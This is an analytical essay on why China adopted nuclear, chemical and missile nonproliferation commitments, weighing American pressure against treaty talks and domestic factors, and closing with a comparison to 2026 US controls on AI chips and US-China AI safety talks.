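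Weapons scientists took up arms control later, in the late 1980s, at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which runs most of the country's nuclear weapons research, and at its Beijing branch, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics. In 1990 the two institutions started master's and doctoral programmes in the physics of arms control. A five-man group in the aerospace ministry spent ten days at the seaside each year discussing papers and advised the foreign ministry without pay.

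At first these specialists seldom met colleagues from other ministries. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against Soviet missiles, gave them a reason to. In October 1986 more than fifty people from the foreign ministry, the military and the research institutes attended China's first large arms control conference, at the resort of Beidaihe. They discussed the American plan and how to organise their own field. No nuclear weapons or aerospace scientist gave a paper, but by the early 1990s scientists from both fields belonged to a group of ten to twenty leading experts who met every month or two.

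In autumn 1997 the foreign ministry replaced its disarmament division, which by then had 15 diplomats, with a full department of about 40. According to Gill and Medeiros, the department had one division for nuclear matters, one for chemical and biological weapons, one for missiles and conventional arms, and one for research. Chinese diplomats told Medeiros that the old division could not manage the work. They also wanted a department head's authority in disputes with other ministries. The ministry was shrinking at the time, so the extra posts are fairly strong evidence that its leaders took arms control seriously.

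### Meetings with foreign specialists

Chinese weapons scientists began meeting foreign arms control experts regularly at a series of conferences that started in Beijing in 1988. Two Chinese institutes organised the conferences with the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO), based in Rome. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, helped the Institute of Applied Physics write its first application to an American foundation, and the resulting grant helped pay for the first conference.

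Medeiros took these attendance figures from the lists of participants:

| Year | Chinese participants | Foreign participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 58 | 8 |
| 1992 | 85 | 24 |
| 2000 | 97 | 50 |

The number of Chinese participants grew by two-thirds over the period and the number of foreigners grew sixfold, so the growth reflects foreign interest in China at least as much as Chinese interest in arms control. Attendance figures also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The agenda is a little more informative. The first two conferences covered only general topics such as nuclear testing and deep cuts in arsenals. In 1994 a Chinese defence researcher gave a paper on how ballistic missiles affect regional crises, although Chinese experts had rarely discussed missile proliferation publicly.

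American universities and scientific societies ran several other exchanges. By 2000 more than twenty Chinese visitors had studied arms control at Stanford University, and several of the early ones returned home and founded research programmes, including one at the PLA's National Defence University. The US National Academy of Sciences began meeting Chinese weapons scientists in 1988. Eight Chinese experts came to the first meeting and 28 to the third, in 1992. The Chinese experts met among themselves to prepare, and according to Medeiros these sessions led to the group that brought the ministries' specialists together. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, invited younger people to a summer course that nearly fifty Chinese participants had attended by 2001.

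The two governments' laboratories had less contact. In the late 1980s, Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, trained scientists from the China Institute of Atomic Energy in accounting for nuclear material. American weapons scientists also visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, but a planned return visit did not take place. A formal programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories started only in 1995 and had held five major workshops by 1997. The scientists discussed how to verify agreements and to guard and keep track of nuclear material.

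The programme ended in 1999, when Congress responded to the Cox Report by restricting foreigners' access to US laboratories. The exchange had practical value, because a government must be able to account for its plutonium to be sure that none has left the country. But it started three years after China joined the NPT and lasted only about four years, so it can explain little of the change in policy.

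Medeiros finds some signs that the private exchanges changed opinions. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, argued to Chinese scientists that proliferation was dangerous. His arguments apparently helped persuade the Institute of Applied Physics to support joining the NPT. If so, the institute's weapons designers accepted the treaty because they had come to see proliferation as dangerous, which counts as learning. But Medeiros warns that such influence is hard to document. He relies mostly on the order of events and on participants' memories, and Americans who gave time to these meetings would naturally like to think the meetings mattered.

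The same meetings did not always change China's negotiating position. American scientists told their Chinese colleagues that the Soviet Union had gained little from "peaceful nuclear explosions", yet China still asked for an exception for them in the test ban talks. Unless the request was only a way to gain time, either the Chinese scientists were unconvinced or their superiors did not listen to them.

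### From advice to export licences

Advisers occasionally had influence even in the 1980s. Premier Zhao Ziyang asked Zhuang Qubing, a foreign policy researcher, for an internal study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Zhuang's arguments became the basis of China's official position. That position did not require any Chinese ministry to give anything up. The test ban was a harder decision, and the government consulted its specialists for more than two years before making it. Even the Second Artillery, the secretive force that controlled China's nuclear missiles, sent people to discuss the treaty with civilians, which it had not done before. The foreign ministry won the argument over the treaty, but it could hardly have done so in the 1970s, when it had no staff of its own to question what the weapons laboratories told it.

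Lack of knowledge had also hurt the ministry over exports. Gill and Medeiros retell a former Chinese diplomat's story about the sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s. The ministry's American department had seen a draft of the guidelines of the MTCR, the supplier group for missiles, but did not know that another part of the ministry was negotiating with the Saudis over a missile that the guidelines ruled out.

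Ten years later, the ministry was helping to review nuclear and chemical exports. Its new department had divisions for both, so specialists who understood China's commitments could check proposed sales against them. But economic reform had created thousands of small trading firms, and Gill and Medeiros found that officials lacked the resources to inform all of them about the rules.

Expertise was necessary for all this, but Medeiros ranks it below two other conditions: whether Chinese leaders accepted that a particular kind of trade was wrong, and what they wanted from their relations with other countries. In his view, trained staff affect a government's ability to keep a promise more than its willingness, and leaders who care enough can order their ministries to train people. He adds that specialists can make leaders more willing by explaining how a rule serves China's security.

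### What the missile exporters learned

The missile industry also acquired expertise and used it to protect its sales. After the United States imposed sanctions on China over missile technology in 1991, a small group on arms control formed at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which builds surface-to-surface missiles. Its members studied the MTCR and advised Chinese diplomats in talks with the Americans. Also in 1991, aerospace exporters set up an information network whose journal, *Foreign Defence Markets*, ran articles on how the MTCR affected the arms trade. Medeiros thinks they mostly wanted to know what the MTCR restricted so they could sell as much as possible of everything else.

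China officially interpreted its missile promise narrowly. It had agreed to follow only the original 1987 guidelines, which cover missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and had not accepted the annex that lists components and technology. Chinese negotiators said they had their own list but would not show it to the Americans. Gill and Medeiros recount that China could therefore help Iran with a missile of 180 kilometres' range and say it was keeping its promise, even though some of the equipment might also be useful for longer-range missiles.

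Diplomats could be just as precise about nuclear trade. The United States regarded the sale of power reactors to Iran as cancelled, but China still called it "suspended". In late 1997, after China pledged to begin no new nuclear cooperation, a foreign ministry official implied to Gill and Medeiros that it had kept the option of starting again. A ministry with less expertise might not have noticed these distinctions or known how to defend them.

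The companies had strong reasons to look for loopholes. Three research academies in the aerospace industry had each designed a missile for export in the 1980s because the state was giving them too little money. Officials at Polytechnologies, an arms trading firm controlled by the General Staff, told the foreign ministry that their job was to raise funds for China's modernisation and that it was "wrong to sacrifice the number one mission for the sake of foreign affairs." Cruise missile manufacturers objected in the same way in 1997, when the government banned sales to Iran and they lost the revenue.

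Most specialists also worked for an institution with a stake in the outcome. When the government reorganised the defence industries in 1998, the industries' arms control office moved to the new General Armaments Department, a military body that staffed it entirely with officers. Nominally independent groups were also closely tied to the government. In 2001 China announced its first non-governmental arms control association, but it was subordinate to the foreign ministry and had its offices in the ministry's think tank.

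### Whether the United States created the community

Taking part in international negotiations did more than American diplomacy to develop China's community of arms control specialists. In his dissertation's chapter on that community, Medeiros writes that the greatest influences "by far" came from China's participation in these negotiations, and that the United States played a supporting role. His abstract says American diplomacy helped to foster the community, which is compatible with the chapter but less accurate in its emphasis.

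The dates suggest that international negotiations, more than American pressure, led China to build up its arms control staff. China set up the foreign ministry's division, appointed a disarmament ambassador and sent its first officers to Geneva in 1982 and 1983, soon after it joined the UN talks and years before the American sanctions of the 1990s. When the ministry founded its arms control department in 1997, China had just finished negotiating the test ban and was about to receive inspectors under the CWC. The talks with the United States on nuclear trade added to the ministry's work, but it would have needed more staff even without them.

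American policy mattered most where there was no treaty to negotiate. Missiles are the clearest case, because Chinese aerospace engineers had little reason to study the MTCR until Washington punished their companies. American demands also made the Chinese nuclear industry learn about safeguards in the 1980s, although China was joining the IAEA and negotiating with France and Britain at the same time.

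Much of the other evidence for American influence concerns universities, scientific societies and foundations, which were not carrying out US diplomacy. The US government closed the only official programme between US and Chinese weapons laboratories. It would be fairer to say that the UN talks produced most of China's arms control diplomats and that private Americans helped to train many of its scientists and academics. Medeiros knew these exchanges well but was not a detached observer. He worked at the Monterey Institute, which trained young Chinese diplomats, and had been the first visiting fellow at a new arms control centre in Beijing.

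### Which promises China kept when relations soured

A dispute over missile defence at the end of the 1990s was a rough test of whether Chinese beliefs had changed. The Clinton administration increased spending on missile defences, which China feared would cancel out its small nuclear force, and Congress debated supplying them to Taiwan. Many Chinese specialists told Medeiros that arms control had brought China little benefit, and some thought it had left China with fewer ways to pressure the United States.

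American scientists helped the Chinese argue more effectively against missile defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists explained to its Chinese visitors why advanced missile defences could upset the nuclear balance, and encouraged them to raise the issue with their foreign ministry. The visitors did so in the mid-1990s, and the ministry adopted the argument soon afterwards.

In January 1999 a large Chinese delegation went to Washington to discuss a treaty that would end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. By all accounts it was better prepared than its hosts. The treaty suited China, which had not made such material for years and would have liked to limit India. But within months China refused to negotiate on it unless the Conference on Disarmament also negotiated a treaty on weapons in space, and the conference stalled. This looks much more like adaptation than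 learning, since China used a measure it favoured as a bargaining chip.

Few Chinese policymakers had ever accepted the American view that missiles were an especially dangerous kind of weapon. In the late 1990s Chinese companies increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme, which Medeiros considers a clear breach of a June 1998 joint statement with the United States on missile exports to India and Pakistan. He cannot say whether the government approved the sales as a signal to Washington or simply did not stop them, and India's nuclear tests gave China another motive for helping Pakistan. In November 2000, under threat of sanctions, China promised to write missile export regulations, but the sales continued into 2001.

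Yet Medeiros found no sign that China's commitment to the NPT or the CWC was weakening. Chinese officials were angry about missile defence whichever commitment they were considering, but they weakened only the one they had never believed in. This is the best evidence that they had, to some extent, learned the case for nuclear nonproliferation. It also fits the Chinese articles that began to appear before the sanctions of the 1990s and presented the NPT as protection against a Japanese or Taiwanese bomb.

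Chinese leaders who had learned nothing about arms control might have behaved the same way, because breaking the NPT, which had well over a hundred members, would have harmed China more than loosely interpreting a promise to one government. The NPT also protects China's position as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so China has a reason to support it whatever its officials think about proliferation in general.

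China learned about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but did not come to favour negotiated limits on its own arsenal. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes Elbridge Colby, a defence official under President Trump, who called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" to reduce nuclear risks. Frank Klotz, a nuclear policy official under President Obama, likewise saw no Chinese interest in formal talks on limiting or reducing China's nuclear weapons.

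## How much each explanation accounts for

The United States pressed China at least as hard over missiles as over nuclear exports, but achieved much less. By 2002 it had imposed sanctions on China six times for weapons-related exports, four of them over missile technology. An account of why China changed has to explain this failure as well as the agreements American negotiators obtained. Medeiros tries to explain both with a model in which American policy is the main cause of change, but conditions inside China limit its effect.

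### American pressure and Chinese conditions

Medeiros divides American policy into economic and political rewards and penalties. The economic rewards included access to reactors and permission for Chinese rockets to launch American satellites, and the economic penalties were sanctions. The political rewards included the prospect of better relations and changes in American policy on Taiwan. The political penalties were formal protests, bad publicity and breaks in relations.

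In his model, three conditions in China determined how well these tools worked:

- whether Chinese leaders accepted that a particular kind of trade was wrong
- whether the government could control its exporters, which depended on its laws and staff and on how much the companies stood to gain from selling
- what China wanted from the United States, compared with what it wanted from partners such as Pakistan and Iran

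In 1997 all three conditions favoured controls on nuclear exports. Many Chinese officials accepted the case against spreading nuclear weapons, the nuclear industry was small and centralised enough to supervise, and Jiang Zemin wanted a successful summit. Only one of these conditions, the wish for good relations with Washington, ever favoured controls on missile exports. Few Chinese strategists classed missiles with weapons of mass destruction, the aerospace industry was large and wanted the sales, and China had its own reasons to arm Pakistan.

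Medeiros considers acceptance of the norm the most important condition for lasting change, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that American policy best explains what happened. The United States used similar tools in both cases, so its policy can't explain why the results differed. American policy better explains when China acted and exactly what it promised.

The three conditions can also explain almost any result after the event, because we can infer from the outcome whether they were favourable. To avoid this, we need evidence other than China's compliance to judge whether Chinese officials accepted a norm. Medeiros uses Chinese articles, official statements and positions on treaties, and some of the articles on nuclear weapons predate the American pressure of the 1990s. But he also thinks that American diplomats and scientists helped to persuade Chinese specialists. If so, acceptance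 of the norm was partly a result of American influence, which is hard to measure.

### How Medeiros rates American influence

The table below summarises his ratings. "Major" means that a change probably needed American action, and "supportive" means that American action only hastened or deepened it.

| American influence | Chinese decisions and changes |
|---|---|
| None | Joining the NPT; joining the CWC and adopting the export laws it requires |
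| Supportive | Accepting the principle of nuclear nonproliferation; joining the IAEA and the Zangger Committee; the Algerian reactor; the pledge of May 1996; limits on nuclear trade with Iran in the early 1990s; export control regulations; the growth of an expert community |
| Major | The missile promises; the ban on nuclear cooperation with Iran; the ban on selling Iran C-801 and C-802 cruise missiles; controls on chemicals outside the CWC's list |
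| Negative | Doubts about the value of arms control; partial reversal of promises to the United States; less interest in multilateral agreements; faster and wider modernisation of strategic forces |

Every decision in the "major" category goes beyond what a treaty required of China. American influence was apparently greatest where China had no treaty duty and few other governments were asking it to act. Medeiros writes that the United States succeeded mostly in the "supportive" category, which is a more modest claim than the one in his introduction.

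His rating of US influence on the May 1996 pledge looks too low. He writes that the United States "coerced" China into interpreting its NPT obligations strictly and that there is "little evidence" China would have done so otherwise, which meets his own definition of major influence. The lower rating is easier to defend for the Algerian reactor, because China had promised in 1984 to export only under safeguards.

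The table omits the test ban and China's support for extending the NPT in 1995. Medeiros had a reason to leave them out, since he was studying export restraint. But the decision on the test ban required the largest sacrifice from China's military, and Japan, Central Asia and the developing countries all played a part in it.

### Which decisions depended on the United States

The next table, which adds the test ban, is an interpretation of the evidence. The third column gives an estimate of whether China would have made the same decision without American action.

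| Decision | Most likely causes | Without American action? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT, 1992 | Growing membership, superpower disarmament, fear of a Japanese or Taiwanese bomb; isolation affected the timing | Yes | Good: the debate began by 1988 |
| Joining the CWC, 1993–97 | Equal terms, wide membership, a claim on Japan | Yes | Good |
| Signing the CTBT, 1996 | Reputation, neighbours' protests, Japanese aid | Probably | Fair: several causes at once |
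| Safeguards in Algeria, 1991 | American pressure and the 1984 promise | Perhaps, but later | Fair |
| Pledge of May 1996 | Threat of sanctions over the ring magnets | Probably not | Good on timing |
| Nuclear export regulations, 1997 | Embarrassment over the magnets, the nuclear agreement, the summit | Yes, but later and perhaps unpublished | Fair: relies on interviews |
| Ending nuclear cooperation with Iran, 1997 | The summit and the nuclear agreement | Very unlikely | Good |
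| Missile promises, 1988–2000 | Sanctions and satellite launches | Very unlikely | Good for the promises, poor for their effect |

The missile promises are the clearest case of American influence because China usually got something in return. In his 2001 article, Medeiros says that China agreed in the late 1980s to stop exporting intermediate-range missiles in exchange for American offers to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. The United States imposed sanctions over missile technology in 1991 and lifted them in March 1992, a month after China promised to follow the MTCR guidelines.

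Much the same happened after August 1993, when the United States imposed sanctions over the alleged sale of missile parts to Pakistan. In October 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", meaning the range and payload they were capable of, regardless of what the seller advertised. The United States lifted the sanctions on 1 November. In November 2000 China promised to publish a control list for missile technology, and the State Department waived sanctions for earlier exports.

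The promises had less effect on what Chinese companies sold. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for allegedly sending missile components to Pakistan. Testifying the following month, Yuan called the evidence on whether sanctions changed China's behaviour "inconclusive", but he found that China had moved from selling whole missiles to selling mostly parts and technology, and to fewer countries. American pressure may therefore have limited the trade without ending it.

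Rewards also had limited effect. Between 1989 and 2001, American presidents granted 20 waivers for Chinese rockets to launch American satellites, and the Clinton administration offered to expand the programme if China joined the MTCR. In June 1998 China agreed only to "actively study" membership. According to Medeiros, China agreed even to that in exchange for a clarification of American policy on Taiwan, and senior Chinese arms control officials opposed it.

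### Integration, other countries and domestic politics

The main rival explanation is that China would have accepted nonproliferation anyway as it joined international institutions. Medeiros finds this argument in earlier work by Wendy Frieman and by Michael Swaine and Alastair Iain Johnston. He accepts that it fits China's entry into the IAEA and the NPT, but thinks it doesn't explain why China complied with its commitments, wrote export regulations or limited its missile sales.

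The ring magnets support him on compliance, since China was already an NPT member when a state company sold them.

His reply goes too far on regulations, because China adopted the chemical controls of 1995 as a result of joining a treaty. China also joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, six years after it had secured the American nuclear agreement. But American companies were again hoping to sell China reactors that year, so this case can't clearly show what China would have done without an incentive.

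Some of the disagreement is about what China's conduct should be compared with. In *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, which covers 1985 to 2001, Frieman finds that China did not always meet American expectations but performed acceptably by international standards. By treaty standards, China's plan to sell power reactors to Iran was legitimate trade, and cancelling it was a favour to Washington. If we count only what treaties required, there is less change to explain and the United States matters less. The magnet sale is a problem for her account too, because it apparently breached the NPT itself.

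Medeiros also argues that no other country played a comparable part, and for exports he is mostly right. In the 1980s Britain and France required China to join the IAEA before they would sign nuclear trade agreements, but in his view they were following the American lead, and they did not make compliance a priority in the 1990s. Israel, a partial exception, reportedly pressed China over missile sales to the Middle East, and he thinks it probably contributed to China's cancelling a sale of M-9 missiles to Syria. Israel's sales of military technology gave it some leverage, but he found too little public evidence to say how much it mattered.

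His reply discusses Britain, France and Israel but not Japan. Yet in a note to his 2001 article, he wrote that Japan had made nonproliferation central to its relations with China before the Japanese prime minister visited in August 1991. He called the timing of China's NPT announcement "a tactical gesture to win favor with Japan".

Asian governments also influenced China's openness about its forces. Gill and Medeiros recount that in August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum that includes China, called on its members to publish annual statements of defence policy. China issued its first arms control white paper about three months later. The United States had also been asking for such a document, but many of China's neighbours already published one, and Gill and Medeiros think China's image among them was an important motive.

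Medeiros calls domestic forces "perhaps the weakest" of the alternative explanations, because Chinese nuclear and missile companies had strong financial reasons to keep exporting. That is a good argument against the view that industry led the change, but it is less convincing against domestic causes in general. Chinese officials themselves began the debate on joining the NPT, and all three conditions in Medeiros's own model are about Chinese beliefs, institutions or interests. His real objection is to the claim that domestic forces started most of the changes.

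Yuan gives the broadest explanation, listing China's need for American technology as well as its security, image and relations with Washington. This allows different decisions to have had different causes, as the evidence suggests they did. But he does not say how much each cause mattered, so his explanation is hard to prove wrong.

Yuan's main example of the security motive is North Korea, whose nuclear programme might lead South Korea and Japan to build nuclear bombs. China privately urged North Korea to show restraint. Yet Yuan also lists North Korea among the few countries still receiving sensitive Chinese technology. Either officials couldn't control the companies involved, or they didn't think these exports were dangerous.

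### What the evidence cannot settle

Medeiros admits that some of the changes were probably "over determined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce them. The causes are hardest to separate for the commitments China made just before the 1997 summit. Medeiros tries to separate them by comparing periods and by comparing nuclear with missile exports, but a comparison of only two kinds of export provides limited evidence.

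He chose these two partly because American policy had consistently concentrated on them. That choice made sense for studying how American pressure worked, but it makes the United States look more important in China's policy as a whole. He had less evidence on chemical weapons and decided against a full case study of them, although China had needed less persuading about them.

He also can't show that more pressure produced more change. That would require measuring each threat and offer, and he says the necessary information is in classified records. He therefore claims only that American pressure or rewards often led to some change.

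Medeiros interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 Americans, including former ambassadors and National Security Council staff. Many of them had taken part in the negotiations, so they knew things that no newspaper had reported, but they also had an interest in how he told the story. An American negotiator would like credit for changing China's policy. A Chinese diplomat might prefer to describe a promise as China's own choice, or as a major concession for which the United States still owed something. Medeiros did not name his Chinese sources, so other scholars cannot easily interview them again.

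Records of the Chinese leadership's own discussions would be better evidence, but they remain closed. American documents help less. For instance, the State Department's secret 1983 assessment of China's aid to Pakistan, now public, is evidence of what China supplied, but not of why it later stopped. A leaked CIA memorandum from September 1996 describes China and Pakistan discussing an American protest over nuclear aid. Similar records from inside the Chinese government could show whether leaders worried more about sanctions, the summit or their reputation.

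Later scholars still disagree about how to interpret the change. In *From Opponent to Proponent*, Zhang (2015) calls China's nuclear nonproliferation policy a "rational evolution". That description could fit a government avoiding sanctions, protecting its image or guarding against a Japanese bomb, so it is not by itself evidence for one cause over another.

Scholars similarly disagree about American influence on the nonproliferation regime as a whole. In an H-Diplo roundtable (2024), a reviewer of a book by Gibbons agrees with her that the United States is still at the regime's centre, but thinks she understates American coercion, especially over the NPT's extension in 1995. Medeiros describes the American and Chinese campaigns for extension as complementary, with American diplomats lobbying openly around the world while China worked quietly among developing countries, so China is not an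 obvious example of such coercion.

### When American policy set cooperation back

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called it an accident. China cancelled almost all its nonproliferation talks with Washington and did not resume them until July 2000.

China was selective about what it stopped during the freeze. Chinese and American officials still met in Beijing to prepare for the 2000 NPT review conference, which agreed on a final document for the first time since 1985. China evidently wanted the treaty to succeed even when it was angry with the United States. The cancelled talks covered many of the subjects on which Washington wanted more from China, so China could retaliate by withholding them while losing little itself.

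A dispute over Taiwan had already caused a similar setback. China had been reporting its arms trade each year to a United Nations register, but submitted nothing in 1998 or 1999. It stopped in protest because the United States had listed its arms exports to Taiwan in the register, and China does not recognise Taiwan as a country.

American plans for missile defence did more lasting harm than the bombing because they threatened China's nuclear deterrent. Medeiros attributes all the negative changes in his ratings to these plans. That is plausible for China's loss of interest in new agreements, but less so for the modernisation of its forces. By his own account, China was already in the middle of a major nuclear and missile modernisation programme when the test ban talks began in 1994, so the plans may have led China to do more but did not start the programme.

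China could also weaken a promise without withdrawing it. In June 1998 it agreed with the United States to prevent exports that would help India or Pakistan build ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. Sha Zukang later said publicly that China did not necessarily consider the M-11, a Chinese short-range missile, to be nuclear-capable, an interpretation that would exclude it from the agreement.

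Medeiros thinks American diplomacy taught Chinese officials to treat their promises to Washington as conditional, because the United States repeatedly asked for more than treaties required and offered better relations in return. This was most true of missiles, where all of China's commitments had come out of talks with Washington.

The bargaining cannot be the whole explanation, because China had an older grievance over Taiwan. The United States made commitments about its arms sales to the island in a joint communiqué of August 1982, and China regarded continued sales as a violation. Washington refused to treat those sales as a proliferation issue. China might therefore have used its missile exports as leverage even if the United States had bargained differently. In April 2001, Beijing warned that planned American arms sales to Taiwan could damage cooperation on nonproliferation, according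 to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001).

Some of what Chinese officials told Medeiros may also have been bargaining. He spent ten months in Beijing in 2000, when China was trying to stop American missile defences. Officials had good reason to tell an American researcher that their promises depended on American policy, whether or not they intended to break those promises.

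If China kept its promises to Washington only while relations were good, it should have abandoned its promise on Iran after the embassy bombing. There is no clear sign that it did, since it did not revive the large reactor contracts. Restarting them would have been conspicuous and expensive, whereas a company could quietly sell missile parts to Pakistan and the government could deny it.

By 2002 Medeiros expected sanctions to become less effective, because they did China little harm and its leaders increasingly dismissed the bad publicity. He thought the United States would have to rely more on political rewards and penalties, even though these would strengthen the Chinese view that nonproliferation promises depended on good relations between the two countries. He suggested reducing that risk by also helping China improve its export control system. The two governments had begun to discuss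 a joint working group on enforcement.

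## US leverage over China on AI compared with the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States wanted China to stop supplying nuclear, chemical and missile technology to other countries. Its controls on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, instead aim to deny technology to China itself. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the latest rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes the rule's purpose as stopping foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests."

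In the 1990s, China usually knew what it had to do to get something the United States was withholding, as with the four conditions for nuclear trade. The United States has set no such conditions for lifting the chip controls. Supporters of the controls object to China having the chips at all, so China cannot expect to obtain them by cooperating.

However, the United States also withheld nuclear reactors from China, and they became a bargaining tool once American negotiators set conditions for selling them. The United States could in principle use chips in the same way.

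### Whether Washington has offered chips for safety

The two governments have so far discussed AI safety and chips separately. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and the Trump administration's lead on China, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in policy on exports of chips by Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

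None of these reports mentions an American offer to relax the controls in return for a safety commitment. An official could have made one in private, but the public position is that safety agreements and technological competition are separate.

China seems content for now to keep chip exports out of the AI talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting called for more coordination on AI risks and did not mention chips. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had said in May that discussing chip exports in other meetings might "create a better atmosphere" for the AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

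### The rule on data centres abroad

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule against a common way around the chip controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centres. The department had previously advised that this was legal because the customer receives no chip, software or technology.

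Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to export the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

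The rule may not be secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers did not cover it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, but the department then issued the rule without waiting for a new law. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

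Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to a scandal that had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign briefly that month. Huang had been a prominent opponent of chip controls. If Doshi is right, the timing had more to do with politics in Washington than with a change in China's conduct, so Beijing would have little reason to think that a concession on AI safety would get the rule withdrawn.

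On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The rule took effect two days later.

A week after the threat, China passed up an easy chance to retaliate. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, but suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November, with the suspension about to expire, the ministry extended it to 27 January 2027. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, stresses that China's general licensing system and its ban on sales to American military users are still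 in force.

The truce runs out on 10 January 2027. The day after China's extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, as saying that Beijing was "having some patience" while American agencies decided what they wanted. It adds that Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Jiang Zemin made his largest concessions in 1997, when he had a party congress and a summit to prepare for. Xi's restraint suggests that he too values the relationship, but while he has kept the truce, he has not accepted limits on China's AI companies.

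### What has changed since the 1990s

China's economy was about a tenth the size of America's in 1996, at market exchange rates, and is now nearly two-thirds as large. The $10 billion in export credits that China risked over the ring magnets came to more than 1 per cent of its annual output. A penalty equal to the same share of output today would exceed $200 billion. The United States could still impose one through tariffs, but doing so would hurt American companies and consumers far more than it would have in 1996.

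China's dependence on American technology has not fallen in the same way. It could buy reactors from other countries in 1997, but it has no comparable choice of suppliers for the best AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The United States is now trying to close both routes. If the forecast was right, they would have supplied almost two-fifths of the total, but how much of that China loses will depend on enforcement.

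The shortage already seems to affect Chinese models. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a fifth of the threshold that both American and Chinese regulators have used to identify the most powerful models.

Yet China is not buying all the American chips it is allowed to. The best chip it can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent has described a "paucity of orders" for it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he attributes this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. An offer of more H200s would therefore be a weak incentive. China would probably want Nvidia's most advanced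 chips or restored access to data centres abroad, the two things American supporters of the controls least want to give it.

China's power to retaliate has changed the most since the 1990s. Its retaliation then, such as cancelling talks, did little direct harm to the American economy. Today China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers need these materials for semiconductors and military equipment. The same article says China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. An American president who threatened sanctions over AI would have to expect export controls in response, which Clinton did not have to consider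 over the magnets.

China's government would have relatively few AI companies to supervise, whereas in the 1990s thousands of trading firms could sell chemicals or dual-use goods. ChinaTalk lists only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), all made by Moonshot AI, Baidu or Alibaba. Four other companies, DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai, have models with around 1 trillion.

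Chinese officials can therefore meet the main developers in person, and have done so. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. The number of firms would matter more if an agreement also covered smaller models, because many more companies and universities can build them.

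### China's use of export controls

China wrote its first export controls to comply with a treaty or satisfy the United States. It now also uses export controls to pressure other governments, often justifying them as nonproliferation measures. In June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities, citing "international obligations such as non-proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

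The following month the European Union put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on a sanctions list over Russia. The next day China restricted 14 European entities. Its Commerce Ministry cited nonproliferation duties and described the step as a response to the EU's "egregious acts" (MOFCOM, 2026). Because the numbers match, it seems unlikely that officials started by reviewing which European buyers were dangerous.

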